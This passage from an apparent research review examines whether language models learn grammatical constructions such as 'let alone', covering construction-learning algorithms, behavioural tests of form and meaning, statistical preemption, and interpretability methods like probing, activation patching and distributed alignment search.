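Gries gives the example of "fool someone into thinking". In sentences of the type "verb someone into doing something", *thinking* follows 46 of the 147 uses of *fool* but only 31 of the 1,439 uses of other verbs. Knowing that the first verb is *fool* therefore raises the probability of *thinking* by 0.29, and knowing that the second verb is *thinking* raises the probability of *fool* by 0.53. *Frequency vs. Association for Constraint Selection in Usage-Based Construction Grammar* (2019) compared the two methods across eight languages and found that choosing slots by association worked better than choosing them by frequency.

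For each sentence, the algorithm keeps the sequence with the strongest associations as a candidate. It then looks for the set of candidates $G$ that gives the shortest total description of a test corpus $D$:

$$\min_G \{L_1(G) + L_2(D \mid G)\}$$

$L_1$ is the length of the grammar and $L_2$ is the length of the corpus when the grammar is used to encode it. If storing a pattern takes 40 bits and each use of it saves 2 bits, the pattern has to occur more than 20 times to be worth keeping. This criterion is clear and repeatable, and it resembles the trade-off in an SAE, which also has to rebuild its data from a limited set of parts. But it selects patterns that compress the corpus, whether or not they carry meaning.

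Finally, the algorithm reads another two million words in samples of 100,000 and drops any construction missing from four samples in a row. At the rate it appears in COCA, *let alone* would occur less than once per sample on average, so this rule could easily discard the expression that construction grammarians have studied most closely.

Dunn ended up with 12,856 constructions. Some are ones a linguist might list, such as *play* + determiner + noun ("play the part", "play the king") and *the most* + adjective + noun. Others, like *but I* + verb, stop in the middle of a clause. Dunn explains that linguists tend to prefer self-contained units, whereas the algorithm often puts boundaries at words that link one unit to the next.

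The meanings are looser too. Dunn describes one pattern as movement in relation to a place, but its examples include "lying on the floor" as well as "leaped into a carriage". The clusters capture which words occur in similar contexts, not what a whole pattern means. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) starts instead from text with meanings already marked, so the result depends on which meanings the annotators chose to mark.

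### How stable are the results?

If the algorithm found real units of a language, it should find many of the same ones in different texts. Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi (2021), in *Learned Construction Grammars Converge Across Registers Given Increased Exposure*, tested this in 12 languages. They learned separate grammars from Twitter, Wikipedia and web pages, raising the amount of text from 100,000 to two million words, and measured the overlap between grammars $A$ and $B$ as the number of constructions in both divided by the number in either:

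$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi allowed for small differences, so two constructions with six slots counted as the same if they agreed on five. This raised the overlap for the Germanic languages from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Two grammars of equal size with an overlap of 0.4 share about 57% of their constructions. When the researchers gave more weight to constructions that were frequent in a separate corpus, the overlap was between about 0.7 and 0.8, and in most languages it changed little after an early rise.

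So the procedure finds a fairly stable core and a much less stable remainder. SAEs show a similar pattern, in that the features that don't recur with a new random seed are mostly the rarely active ones. The amounts of overlap aren't comparable, because the SAEs were trained on the same text and the grammars were learned from different text. But the similarity is a problem for anyone hoping to check unstable features against a fixed list of constructions, because both inventories are least reliable for rare patterns, where a construction label would add the most.

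*Exposure and Emergence in Usage-Based Grammar* (2022) applies the same kind of model to 35 languages, so the procedure is repeatable and isn't tied to English. This doesn't show that the procedure is correct.

### Do the criteria exclude anything?

Linguists have mostly identified constructions by two criteria, unpredictability and frequency. Fillmore and colleagues' test is based on unpredictability, the older criterion. Under Goldberg's early definition, which Stefanowitsch and Gries adopt, a construction is a pattern that can't be fully predicted from other constructions already established in the language. Goldberg later included fully predictable patterns if they are frequent enough for speakers to store. Dunn combines the two criteria, including a pattern in the grammar if it is sufficiently frequent or sufficiently irregular.

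Requiring unpredictability excludes many patterns, but which ones depends on what the linguist has already accepted. "He gave them a hand" has a meaning that the double-object pattern and the word *hand* don't supply, so *give someone a hand* clearly qualifies as a construction. "She baked him something" is less clear. If the grammar already contains a double-object pattern that means transfer, the sentence is predictable and needs no separate entry. If the grammar contains only the verb *bake* and general rules for combining words, it doesn't explain the implied transfer. Two linguists could therefore apply the criterion correctly and still produce different lists of constructions because they started from different grammars.

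The frequency criterion has no agreed threshold, and it isn't clear which corpus should supply the count. *Let alone* is three times as common in COCA as in the text used to train the Pythia models, where Scivetti and colleagues count 2,874 uses per billion tokens. If the threshold fell between the two figures, the phrase would be frequent enough in COCA but not in the Pythia text. *Let alone* would still count as a construction because its meaning is unusual, but a regular phrase with the same frequencies would count only if COCA were used.

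Using association instead of frequency would explain why *hazard a guess* deserves an entry, but it would also give entries to too many other patterns. Stefanowitsch and Gries found that even the English past tense strongly attracts some verbs and repels others. They could partly explain why it attracts *say*, which people use to report speech in stories, but not why it repels *use* and *put*. In a large enough corpus, almost any pattern will have a statistically significant association with some words.

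The charge that the two criteria together admit nearly any pattern is therefore largely right for common patterns. An alternative would be to require several properties at once, as Hunston and Francis do in a related approach called pattern grammar. They require a pattern to be relatively frequent, to occur with a particular word or class of words, and to contribute a clear meaning. These criteria exclude a verb followed by *in* and a place, as in "She slept in the garden", because that pattern occurs with many kinds of verbs and adds little to their meaning. The either/or test would admit it for its frequency alone. But *Corpora and grammar* points out that pattern grammar has no frequency threshold either, and that its users don't always apply the criteria strictly.

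A usage-based linguist can reply that we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary. If constructions are clusters of memories, some will be stronger than others, and there is no exact point at which a pattern becomes a construction, just as there is no exact number of hairs a person has to lose to be bald. This is a sensible view of human memory, but it leaves open which patterns should go into a feature vocabulary.

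It is risky to count a pattern as a construction because a language model's activations distinguish it from similar ones, as Dunn and Eida (2025) show in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*. They collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary constructions, such as passives and double-object sentences, and averaged the activations of Pythia-1.4B over each sentence. A probe could tell the five constructions apart with scores between 0.79 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They then used an algorithm to divide the sentences of each construction into two groups and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. The scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 in nine of ten tests, and in the tenth the algorithm found only one group. Dunn and Eida could see no grammatical difference between the groups when they read the sentences. For example, "He bought a gatehouse" was in one group and "He bought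 a postcard" was in the other.

Dunn and Eida conclude that the model has constructions that people don't know. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the algorithm had already grouped the sentences by their activations. It assigns each sentence to the nearer of two central points, so a flat boundary always separates the groups, and a simple probe should find it easily. The result does support their warning that a successful probe can't show that a construction exists. They cite the linguist Bert Cappelle, who has asked whether construction grammar can be proven wrong, and they argue that the field still lacks a reproducible definition of its basic unit. They themselves relied on introspection to judge that the extra groups weren't real constructions.

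Claims about particular constructions are easier to refute than the general definition if there are near misses, such as "it costs much less", to test them on. Most of the 12,856 patterns in Dunn's grammar can't be tested this way. Every sentence that contains *but I* followed by a verb is an example of *but I* + verb, so there are no near misses with the same form. A label based on such a pattern could still be right or wrong about when a feature is active, but it would describe only the inputs that activate the feature.

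## Whether language models learn both the form and the meaning of constructions

Labeling a feature "the *let alone* construction" implies that it both responds to a form and contributes a meaning. If language models learned only the forms of constructions, such labels would be misleading, even if they accurately predicted which sentences activate a feature. Researchers can test for knowledge of form and meaning without looking inside a model, by measuring which sentences it assigns high probability and which conclusions it draws from them.

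### Early tests

Research of this kind began with CxGBERT, a 2020 study which found that BERT had learned a good deal about constructions. In 2022, Weissweiler and colleagues tested form and meaning separately for *the X-er, the Y-er*. The models could recognise the pattern but did badly when they had to use its meaning. They often failed at inferences such as concluding from "The harder you work, the stronger you become" and "Ann works harder than Beth" that Ann becomes stronger.

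In *Constructions Are So Difficult…*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) compared sentences that look alike but differ in what causes what. In "It was so big that it fell over", the size caused the fall. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed caused the happiness. In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part causes the other.

To test meaning, they removed *so* and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether the shorter sentence followed from the original. "I was happy that I was freed" follows from "I was so happy that I was freed", but "I was happy that I cried" doesn't follow from "I was so happy that I cried", because in the shorter sentence the crying is the reason for the happiness. The models nearly always answered that the shorter sentence followed, so they were right about 90% of the time when it did and less than 10% of the time when it didn't.

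The results for form were also poor. The models rejected ungrammatical sentences like "It was big that it fell over" only 36–40% of the time. However, answering questions about grammar takes more than a grasp of the grammar itself, for people as well as models.

### Measuring form without asking questions

In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain used the same sentences but worked directly with probabilities. They tested models that fill in hidden words, including eight trained on only 10 or 100 million words. A child probably encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13.

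The main measure is global affinity, the probability a model gives to the original word when that word is hidden and the rest of the sentence is visible. In "It was ___ big that it fell over", hardly anything but *so* will fit, whereas "I was ___ happy that I was freed" also allows *very* or *just*. The affinity of *so* should therefore be higher in the first sentence. In the best model trained on 100 million words, *so* had a higher affinity in a randomly chosen sentence of the first type than in one of the other types 93.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For RoBERTa-large, trained on about 30 billion words, the figure was 99.4%. Even small models can therefore learn the form that looked so difficult in the question-and-answer test.

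A second measure, local affinity, tests whether two words in a sentence depend on each other. Hide word $i$ in sentence $s$ and record the model's probabilities for that position. Then hide word $j$ as well and see how much they change:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i\}},\ P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i,j\}}\right)$$

In "I was so happy that I won that I smiled", *so* belongs with the second *that*, which introduces the result. The best small model linked *so* to the correct *that* in 93.5% of such sentences, despite the other *that* in between.

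The amount of training text mattered most for constructions with rare fixed words. When either word of *let alone* was hidden, the best model trained on 100 million words gave it a probability of about 94%. For *much less*, the probabilities were only 62% for *much* and 52% for *less*. The best model trained on 10 million words gave about 50% for the words in *let alone* and under 6% for those in *much less*.

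The models also learned patterns with open slots. In phrases like "day upon day", both nouns must be the same. When one noun was hidden in phrases that had never occurred in its training text, the best small model gave that noun an average probability of 81%. A rule for repeating the noun would be enough to produce this result, even if the model had not learned that the phrase describes a long succession of days.

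High affinity is evidence only that a model has learned a construction's form. The experiment that came closest to testing meaning compared figurative and literal uses of expressions such as "keep your nose clean". The best small model scored 55%, barely better than guessing.

### From coloured boxes to tiny rocks

*Unpacking Let Alone* tested whether models trained on 100 million words learn both the form and the meaning of *let alone*. Scivetti and colleagues trained two models from scratch and checked three restrictions that apply to *let alone* but not to *and*. The models scored 88% on the ban on joining complete clauses, 96.5% on the ban on replacing *and* with *let alone* in sentences like "It's shrimp and squid that Max won't eat", and 98.6% on the need for a negative. They scored close to chance, as they should, on two variations that the construction allows, so they were not simply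 treating every unusual sentence with *let alone* as bad.

The test of meaning used sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". The black ones must be more expensive, so *let alone* should make a follow-up sentence saying this more probable than *and* would. Each item counted as correct only if the model also passed with the colours swapped, which put chance at 25%. The models scored 4.9%. They probably fell so far below chance because they responded to the colours themselves, since a model that always favoured "black" would get one version right and the other wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on a version of the test that used prompts, so the items were solvable.

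But red and black sunglasses have no obvious order of price. A small model might understand *let alone* when the scale is clear, but fail here only because it can't invent one. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti and colleagues addressed this problem by using adjectives that already form scales, such as *tiny* and *huge* or *bad* and *great*. They filled 198 templates to make about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each of four constructions: *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*.

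Familiar scales create a new problem, because a model may prefer "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" to the same sentence with "harder" simply because it is true. The version with *or* controls for this. Write $\iota$ for surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability in its context. For each context, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = \iota(\text{harder}) - \iota(\text{easier})$$

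and counted the item as correct if $\Delta$ was larger after *let alone* than after *or*. Suppose a model gives these surprisals, in bits (the numbers are invented):

| Context | "easier" | "harder" | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one. | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. | 19 | 24 | 5 |

After *or*, the true sentence is $2^3 = 8$ times as probable as the false one, which reflects what the model has learned about rocks. After *let alone*, it is $2^5 = 32$ times as probable. The construction increased the ratio, so the model passes. If $\Delta$ after *let alone* had been 2, the model would have failed, even though the true sentence would still have been more probable. Chance is 50%, and scores well below that mean the construction usually shifted the probabilities the wrong way.

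The test doesn't measure the size of the shift, so a model could score 100% with tiny shifts if they always went in the right direction.

### The results for 36 models

Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 models with between 68 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The results selected here are averages across the four constructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
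|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 260 billion | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 3 billion | 84.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 160 billion | 99.3% | 61.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 260 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
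| OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Models of every size did well on form, but most of the smaller ones did poorly on meaning. Of the 14 models with fewer than 350 million parameters, 12 scored between 32% and 53% on meaning. The exceptions were GPT-2 and an Ettin model with 150 million parameters, which scored 78%. Most models with more than roughly 400 million parameters beat chance, and a few exceeded 90%.

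Larger models generally did better, though not consistently. Pythia-1B scored 71%, well above the larger Pythia-1.4B. Across all 36 models, the number of parameters predicted the meaning score, but the amount of training text had no clear effect after controlling for size. OLMo 2 13B scored only 64% after training on about 19 times as much text as Pythia-12B.

These differences matter for labelling because researchers have often studied SAEs in small models. A label that included the meaning of *let alone* would very likely be wrong for a feature of Pythia-70M, whose features McCann examined, but could be right for a feature of Pythia-12B that is active on the same sentences.

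Scivetti and colleagues also conclude that models trained on human-scale data failed every test of meaning, but the smallest training set they list has about 3 billion tokens, at least 30 times what a child encounters. The 4.9% score on the coloured objects is better evidence for that conclusion. So is *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026), which tested the meanings of nine constructions and found that models trained on 10 or 100 million tokens performed near chance.

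### Form before meaning

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so Scivetti and colleagues could test Pythia-12B at 19 stages. Its score on form peaked early, while its score on meaning was still at chance. Its score on meaning then improved gradually. These gains were almost unrelated to gains in form, but were moderately correlated ($\rho = 0.48$) with gains on questions about physical relations between objects.

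The researchers also tested reversed sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", where the construction implies something absurd. Pythia-12B improved on these at about the same time as on the sensible ones, although its final score was somewhat lower. So it had learned something about *let alone* that didn't depend on knowing that huge rocks are harder to lift than tiny ones. Two smaller Ettin models briefly did well early in training, but only on the sensible sentences, which suggests that they relied on general knowledge and succeeded only when the construction agreed with it.

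Oba and Sugawara found a similar order of learning in OLMo 2. By about 50 billion training tokens, the model was choosing the grammatical sentence around 80% of the time on a standard test, and it improved little after that. But its scores on constructional meaning kept rising until the end of training.

This may be partly because the test of meaning is harder. A model can pass the negation test for *let alone* by learning that *not* or *couldn't* usually comes earlier in the sentence, whereas the test of meaning also requires it to compare two things and apply the result to a new sentence. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of form and meaning draw on different parts of grammar and don't prove that models learn the two separately. Still, the right label for a Pythia-12B feature for *let alone* might mention only form early in training and include meaning later.

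### Patterns without fixed words

*Let alone* is identifiable by its two fixed words. The double-object pattern and others like it have no fixed words, so it is harder to show that a model has learned their meaning rather than guessed it from the words in the slots.

Oba and Sugawara tried to separate these possibilities by swapping the names in their sentences. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model should assign a higher probability to Gianna having provided the receipt, and after "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt", to Nancy having provided it. Models of intermediate size often preferred the same answer both times. OLMo 2 answered nearly at random early in training, then relied on shortcuts of this kind, and later became more accurate. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, but Llama 3.1 70B still had trouble with some.

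A harder test replaced the content words with invented ones, as in "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". In an earlier experiment, people could still infer part of that sentence's meaning. On four constructions without fixed words, Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The model therefore got some meaning from the patterns, but most of its success depended on familiar words. Oba and Sugawara point out that the test may be somewhat unfair, because sentences full of invented words are unnatural.

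*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real words in unusual combinations. "I brushed my hair smooth" means that the brushing made the hair smooth. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of word types, but the burying didn't make the scholars alive. On questions about the first kind of sentence, GPT-4o scored 88% and o1 scored 90%, about the same as people. On sentences with the same form but a different constructional meaning, GPT-4o scored 58%, o1 46% and people 83%. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

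One explanation is that people often say "made my hair smooth", so a model can extend that pattern to *brushed*. No single verb dominates the construction in "buried scholars alive", so the model has no comparable starting point. In *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation…*, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) use evidence from constructions to argue more generally that models extrapolate from patterns in their training text, and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. On this view, models are more flexible than systems that only repeat what they have read, but less general than human reasoners.

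*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) says it would count against its account if a model kept performing well when changes to the context ruled out any help from its training patterns. This would be hard to test, because even with access to the training text, it is difficult to show that nothing in it is indirectly useful.

The account is compatible with construction labels, because the pattern from which a model extrapolates could itself be a construction, but it might suggest narrower labels. For example, a feature that is active on "I made my hair smooth" and weakly active on "I brushed my hair smooth" could represent *make* plus an object and an adjective, rather than a pattern that leaves the verb open. The weak activation could then be due to the similarity between the two sentences.

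### Do competing constructions block each other?

Statistical preemption, the idea that hearing one construction teaches learners to avoid a competing one, connects form with function, since the two constructions must be ways of saying the same thing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested it with pairs like "donated the books to the library", which is conventional, and "donated the library the books", which is not. Their measure is the surprisal gap:

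$$\Delta S = S(\text{unconventional}) - S(\text{conventional})$$

Across 80 verbs, the gap in LLaMA-2 7B correlated strongly with human judgements ($r = 0.79$). It was much larger for verbs with a clear conventional alternative (2.36 bits per word) than for equally frequent verbs without one (0.91). This suggests the models respond to competition between patterns, not only to how common a verb is.

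To test for a causal effect, Guo and colleagues further trained a small version of GPT-2 on sets of 5,000 sentences. They chose ten verbs with a moderate preference for the pattern with *to* and varied how often each pattern appeared. Before this training, the gap was a little over 0.9 bits per word.

| Further training | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| three times as many sentences with *to* | +0.73 |
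| equal numbers of both patterns | −0.43 |
| three times as many double-object sentences | −0.29 |
| balanced sentences with ten other verbs | +0.03 |

The results were similar in all five repetitions. Guo and colleagues argue that a model that tracked only frequency would respond equally to both kinds of tripling, whereas preemption predicts a larger effect from the conventional pattern. They acknowledge another explanation, that the extra sentences with *to* reinforced a preference the model already had, while the extra double-object sentences worked against it. Tripling the double-object sentences also reduced the gap less than equalising the two patterns did, which is odd.

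*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The extra training makes the conventional sentence more probable, and this alone can widen the gap between the two sentences' surprisals. If the conventional sentence's surprisal falls from 4 bits to 3.3 while the unconventional sentence's stays at 5, the gap grows from 1 bit to 1.7, although the model assigns the unconventional sentence the same probability as before.

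They therefore measured only the probability of the unconventional sentence, and trained new models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They tested sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary", which "Tommy made Mary laugh" should preempt. For one set of models, they removed every training sentence that used *laugh* in the pattern with *make* and similar verbs. For another set, they removed the same number of other sentences with *laugh*. If preemption worked verb by verb, the first set should have assigned a higher probability to "Tommy laughed Mary".

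For most of the six verbs, the opposite happened, and sentences like "made her laugh" became evidence for "laughed her". Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from verbs like *boil* that the two patterns are related, since people say both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". Removing the pattern with *make* for all verbs at once did produce some preemption, but the effects were generally weak. When the researchers applied the surprisal gap to their own models, three verbs appeared to show preemption, although they did not show it on the direct measure.

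The objection to the measure is convincing. The new experiment is less decisive evidence against preemption in general, because it covers one alternation in small models and some changes to the training text were tiny. For *smile*, the researchers removed only 15 sentences, and the effect reversed when they split the text into tokens differently. At present, there is good evidence that models learn which verbs go with which patterns, but not that they learn this by treating the patterns as competing ways to express the same meaning.

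### False positives

Every test so far has started with a construction that linguists already recognise. Dunn and Eida instead tested constructions that don't exist. Besides the experiment in which a probe separated "He bought a gatehouse" from "He bought a postcard", they gave GPT-4 invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction" and "the Reverted Focus construction". In each prompt, they gave one example and six more sentences, and asked GPT-4 to pick the three that were instances of the named construction. All the sentences had the same construction, so there was no right answer.

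GPT-4's responses rarely contained objections. Dunn and Eida report that it sorted the sentences consistently between 90% and 95% of the time, whichever name or example they used. They argue that a linguist who had proposed one of these constructions would have found apparent confirmation of it.

GPT-4's consistency is hard to interpret because Dunn and Eida don't compare it with random sorting. Six sentences form 15 pairs, while a set of 100 has 4,950, so with 100 prompts for each name, a particular pair would appear only about 0.3 times on average. Most pairs that appeared at all would therefore appear just once, and a single decision can't be inconsistent. Unless Dunn and Eida excluded those pairs, even random choices could have produced a high score. GPT-4 also had to divide the sentences in some way, and it may have done so by length or topic.

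Their warning about confirmation bias doesn't depend on these percentages. They imagine a speaker who knows 10,000 constructions and a model that has learned 9,000 of them, along with 20,000 that no speaker would recognise. Existing tests would score the model at 90%, even though people would know fewer than a third of its constructions.

Tests of form are especially vulnerable to false positives. If two groups of sentences differ in any way, a model will probably represent the difference, and a researcher can mistake it for a construction. One safeguard is to run the same test on arbitrary divisions of sentences that share a construction. If the model separates those just as well, its success with the real construction is weak evidence that it has learned the construction.

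A model is less likely to pass a test of meaning by accident when researchers decide in advance which inference the construction should support. The comparison between *let alone* and *or* has this advantage, and most of the smallest models failed it despite excellent scores on form. But it can only test for meanings that linguists have thought of, so it can't show how many unfamiliar constructions a model has learned.

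### What behaviour can't show

Even a model that passes every test of form and meaning may not store the construction as a unit. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti and colleagues also trained models on text from which they had removed *let alone*, *much less*, *never mind* and *not to mention*. These models still learned the formal restrictions on *let alone*, so they must have inferred them from other sentences. Sensitivity to most of the restrictions disappeared only when the researchers also removed every use of the separate words *let* and *alone*.

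The same uncertainty applies to meaning. Pythia-12B might have one internal component that responds to the whole *let alone* pattern and makes "easier" more probable in the sentence about rocks. Or one component might respond to the negative, another to the contrast between *tiny* and *huge*, and a third to the words *let alone*, and only their combined effect would produce the inference. Both versions could give every test sentence the same probability.

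## Whether constructions appear as units inside models

To learn whether one component or several handle *let alone*, researchers have to look inside the model. So far they have mostly done this with more common patterns, such as questions, relative clauses and the double-object pattern. Some studies find that different constructions have clearly different activations, and others find that constructions share components. These findings are compatible, because two constructions can share a component and still have clearly different activations overall.

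### Probes, patching and alignment search

Graichen and colleagues counted more than 80 specific methods in 140 papers on the internal mechanisms of syntax. Three of them matter most here.

The simplest is the probe. To find out whether a model distinguishes "She gave him a book" from "She gave a book to him", we run it on many sentences of each type, save the activation $x$ at some layer, and train a classifier on most of them. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ and a threshold $c$, and assigns a sentence to the first type if

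$$w \cdot x > c$$

If the probe also does well on the remaining sentences, the activations contain information that separates the two types. But that information may concern a single word, such as *to*, and the model may never use it. Probes can even separate sentences with no visible grammatical difference, as Dunn and Eida showed with their gatehouses and postcards.

**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses the information. It needs two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. After "I know that the man liked", the sentence needs an object such as *him*. After "I know who the man liked", the object has already appeared as *who*, so a full stop can follow. Researchers run the model on the *who* sentence and save the activation of one component. They then run it on the *that* sentence, replacing the same component's activation with the saved one. If the full stop becomes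 more probable and *him* less so, the component carries information about *who*, and that information affects the prediction.

Patching involves no training, and it inserts an activation that the model really produces. A cruder alternative is to set the component to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero, so this can damage the model even if the component has nothing to do with the task. But patching doesn't show what else a component does, or whether the model also needs other components.

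**Distributed alignment search** (DAS) looks for a single direction instead of a whole component. Let $b$ be the activation for the *that* sentence, $s$ the activation at the same place for the *who* sentence, and $a$ a direction of length 1. The method replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $b = (1, 2)$, $s = (4, 3)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The difference $s - b$ is $(3, 1)$ and its dot product with $a$ is 2.6, so $b' = b + 2.6a = (2.56, 4.08)$. The new activation matches $s$ along $a$, where both have the value 4.8, and still matches $b$ at right angles to $a$. Training adjusts only $a$, not the model, until the swap makes the model predict what it would have predicted after the *who* sentence.

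Studies of this kind report how far the swap shifts the odds between the two continuations. With $p$ for probabilities before the swap and $p'$ for probabilities after it, the score for one pair is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(\textit{him})}{p(\text{full stop})} \times \frac{p'(\text{full stop})}{p'(\textit{him})}\right)$$

If *him* is nine times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is nine times as probable as *him* afterwards, the score is ln 81, or about 4.4. A score of 0 means the swap did not change their relative probability.

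DAS trains a direction to have a certain effect, so it may find one that works only on sentences like those in the training set, or one that the model doesn't normally use. The direction is much better evidence if it also works on different sentences. DAS is well suited to testing whether constructions share parts, because researchers can learn a direction from one construction and try it on another.

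### How far apart are two constructions?

The best evidence that constructions have their own representations comes from distances between activations. Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, compared the double-object pattern ("She gave the boy the book") with the *to* pattern ("She gave the book to the boy") in 5,000 sentence pairs with 200 different verbs. People had already marked on a slider which version of each pair they preferred.

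Rakshit and Goldberg sorted the preferred versions into five tiers, from the 10% with the strongest preference to the 10% with the weakest. "Maria asked him some questions" is in the top tier and "Michael took the woman the blanket" is in the bottom one. They ran the sentences through Pythia-1.4B, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each average to 150 numbers, which kept 88% of the variation. Then they measured how far apart the two patterns were in each tier. One of their measures was the energy distance $\mathcal{E}$, where $x$ and $x'$ stand for double-object sentences, $y$ and $y'$ for sentences with *to*, and the bars for averages:

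$$\mathcal{E}^2 = 2\,\overline{\lVert x-y\rVert} - \overline{\lVert x-x'\rVert} - \overline{\lVert y-y'\rVert}$$

One measure is zero if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as sentences of different patterns get further apart relative to sentences of the same pattern. For the other measure, which runs from 0 to 0.693, the researchers scattered 1,000 random points through the space, assigned each sentence to the nearest point, and compared how the two patterns were distributed over the points.

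At nearly every layer, the patterns were furthest apart in the top tier and closest together in the bottom tier. The top tier reached about 0.6 on the second measure. The same ordering appeared in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. We would expect this if the model represented typical and less typical members of each construction, as in Goldberg's theory.

But the words may explain much of the result. In the top tier, the double-object sentences come from pairs in which people preferred that pattern, and the sentences with *to* come from other pairs. The two groups therefore differ in their verbs and nouns as well as their grammar, and averaging over the whole sentence preserves those differences. In the bottom tier, the two groups probably use more similar words. Goldberg would reasonably reply that typical words are part of what a speaker knows about a construction.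 Still, someone choosing a label needs to know whether the construction adds anything beyond the words.

Testing the versions that people didn't prefer would help answer this. If swapping patterns left the top-tier sentences just as far apart, the words would probably account for the distance. If the sentences moved closer together, the fit between the words and the pattern would matter. Either result would still be a correlation, because Rakshit and Goldberg didn't change any activations. They say they are now looking for the circuits behind verb preferences.

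*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* compares four constructions in 800 sentences from fiction: the double-object construction, the *way* construction, and those in "She painted the wall red" and "He pushed the cart into the garage". The researchers trained probes to identify the construction from the activation at a single word, with chance accuracy at 25%. Accuracy was near chance at the first layer and above 90% from the second layer on, even when the probe used only the activation at the subject. The four constructions were most distinct at layer 4, and the *way* construction was the most isolated.

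The *way* construction always contains the word *way*, so its isolation is weak evidence that BERT represents an abstract pattern. The reported accuracy for objects at the first layer, near 25%, is also puzzling. The object is *way* in a quarter of the sentences, so a probe that recognised only this word and guessed the rest would be right about half the time. The researchers found the sentences by searching for certain sequences of word types, such as a noun followed by an adjective, so a probe could also succeed by detecting those sequences.

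The double-object sentences seemed to split into smaller groups by type of verb, with verbs like *give* in one and verbs like *tell* in another. This pattern fits a constructicon better than it fits four separate units. However, the groups appeared in two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate such splits.

### Moving a gap from one construction to another

In "I know who the man liked", linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place after *liked* the gap. The same relation appears in several constructions that otherwise look quite different. The table shows unfinished sentences because the model's prediction of the next word is what matters.

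| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| embedded question | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked |
| main question | Who did the man like | Did the man like |
| relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked |
| cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked |
| pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked |
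| topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked |

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to test whether Pythia models handle these constructions the same way. They counted questions after *know* and after *wonder* separately, which makes seven constructions. They learned directions from six of them and tested each direction on the seventh.

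A direction might transfer only because it makes a full stop more likely, so the study included a control with the same possible next words but no gap. For example, a full stop can follow "Last night some man ran", and *him* can follow "Last night some man liked". A second control tested subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words. In single-clause sentences, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on either control at every word position.

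The transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, even within a single construction, although standard accounts of gaps don't distinguish *who* from *what*. A direction learned from one-clause sentences also lost much of its effect at the first verb of two-clause sentences, and recovered only towards the second verb. A completely general mechanism should not be so sensitive to the type of filler or the number of clauses.

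Frequency seemed to matter too. Rare constructions tended to receive more from the others, and frequent ones tended to give slightly more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model develops robust mechanisms for common constructions because it sees them often, and reuses those mechanisms for rare but similar ones. Relative clauses and topicalisation didn't fit the trend, which the paper attributes to both being unlike the other constructions. The trend is tentative because there were only seven constructions, and the two exceptions were explained afterwards.

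*Filling in the Mechanisms* follows this up with a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words. The researchers learned directions from main questions, which are common, and from topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children. The table gives the average scores at the end of the model's training, using the best layer at each position.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
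|---|---|---|
| questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

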